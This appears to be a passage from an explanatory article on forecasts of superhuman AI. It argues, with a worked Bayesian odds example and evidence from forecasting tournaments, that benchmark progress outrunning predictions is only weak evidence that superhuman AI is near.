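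The forecasting group Sentinel also moved its forecast for superhuman AI earlier, from 2031 to about 2028. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) links the wider shift to earlier dates to the same concern, that AI is speeding up research and could start a runaway loop, but this is another opinion rather than additional evidence.

### Why low benchmark forecasts don't prove that superhuman AI is near

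It is tempting to reason that forecasters have been too cautious about AI again and again, so the people with the earliest dates are probably right. The reasoning works only if those people expected something different from everyone else on the questions that have been settled. In terms of odds,

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if superhuman AI is near / chance of the result if it isn't)

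A result that surprised nearly everybody can still be weak evidence about which long-range view is correct. Suppose someone gives superhuman AI by 2028 a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, and then learns that FrontierMath scores rose very fast. They think a rise that fast had a 30% chance if superhuman AI is near and a 20% chance if it isn't. Their odds then rise to 1.5 to 4, or a probability of 27%.

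Among the 421 forecasters of 2025, those who expected machines to beat people at everything by 2030 were slightly less accurate than those who expected it later, though the difference could be chance. Epoch AI also contrasts Eli Lifland, whose median forecast for general AI was then around 2031, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, who expects it to take decades. They disagree largely about how much a high benchmark score means, so a higher score doesn't settle the question.

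Specialists seem to agree that benchmarks are limited evidence of how fast AI is progressing. For METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters predicted how much faster AI would progress if it reached various milestones. Their forecasts barely changed when they assumed AI could beat people at day-long benchmark tasks. The sample is tiny, but their caution is consistent with the gap Naam found between such tests and OpenAI's internal records.

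Long-range forecasts of AI progress also have no track record. Sarma and colleagues note that the field lacks resolved forecasts for checking anyone's calibration, and that people with similar training who look at the same data reach very different conclusions. Accuracy about next year's test scores may not extend to longer-range forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* leaves open whether short-run accuracy predicts medium-run accuracy, a question to be answered as the tournament's 2030 questions resolve.

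Because the forecasts were too low, people who expected AI capabilities to keep improving at their old pace should still change their view somewhat and expect superhuman AI sooner. For example, someone who chose 2050 because they thought hard mathematics would take until 2054 no longer has that reason. LEAP's experts, whose median in spring 2026 was still 2050, may have other reasons, such as the need for AI to outperform all but the best professionals in every office job at a reasonable cost.

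The forecast for 2027 will be due soon, but it may be hard to score. It depends on whether a company would prefer AI to human researchers, but companies may keep their staff for other reasons, and outsiders can't see which a company would choose. If Lifland and colleagues and their critics agreed now on an observable measure, such as the share of a laboratory's research projects that agents complete without help, they would be less likely to disagree about the result in January 2028.
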